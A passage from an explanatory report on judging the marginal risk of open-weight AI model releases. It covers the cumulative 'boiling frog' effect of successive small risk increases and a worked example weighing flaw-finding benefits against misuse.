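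Small increases also add up if assessors compare each release only with the latest models. Ten successive 10% increases would leave misuse 2.6 times as high as before the first. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) calls this a "boiling frog" problem. For this reason, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that developers should not judge open-weight releases only against earlier ones. Reporting total risk alongside marginal risk would help, but *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* notes that total risk is generally harder to measure.

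Kapoor and colleagues also say that their framework offers no way to weigh marginal risk against marginal benefit. A fair comparison would apply the same test to both. If a similar open-weight model already exists, researchers could have learned many of the same lessons from it, so the new release deserves less credit for carry-over. If 90% of the carry-over would have happened anyway, g falls from 0.5 to 0.05, and each find is worth −0.185 with k still at 0.3. If attackers also have good substitutes and k falls to 0.03, each find is worth about +0.07. Finding all 100 flaws would then produce about 7 units of value before misuse, compared with 26.5 when the release got credit for all the carry-over.
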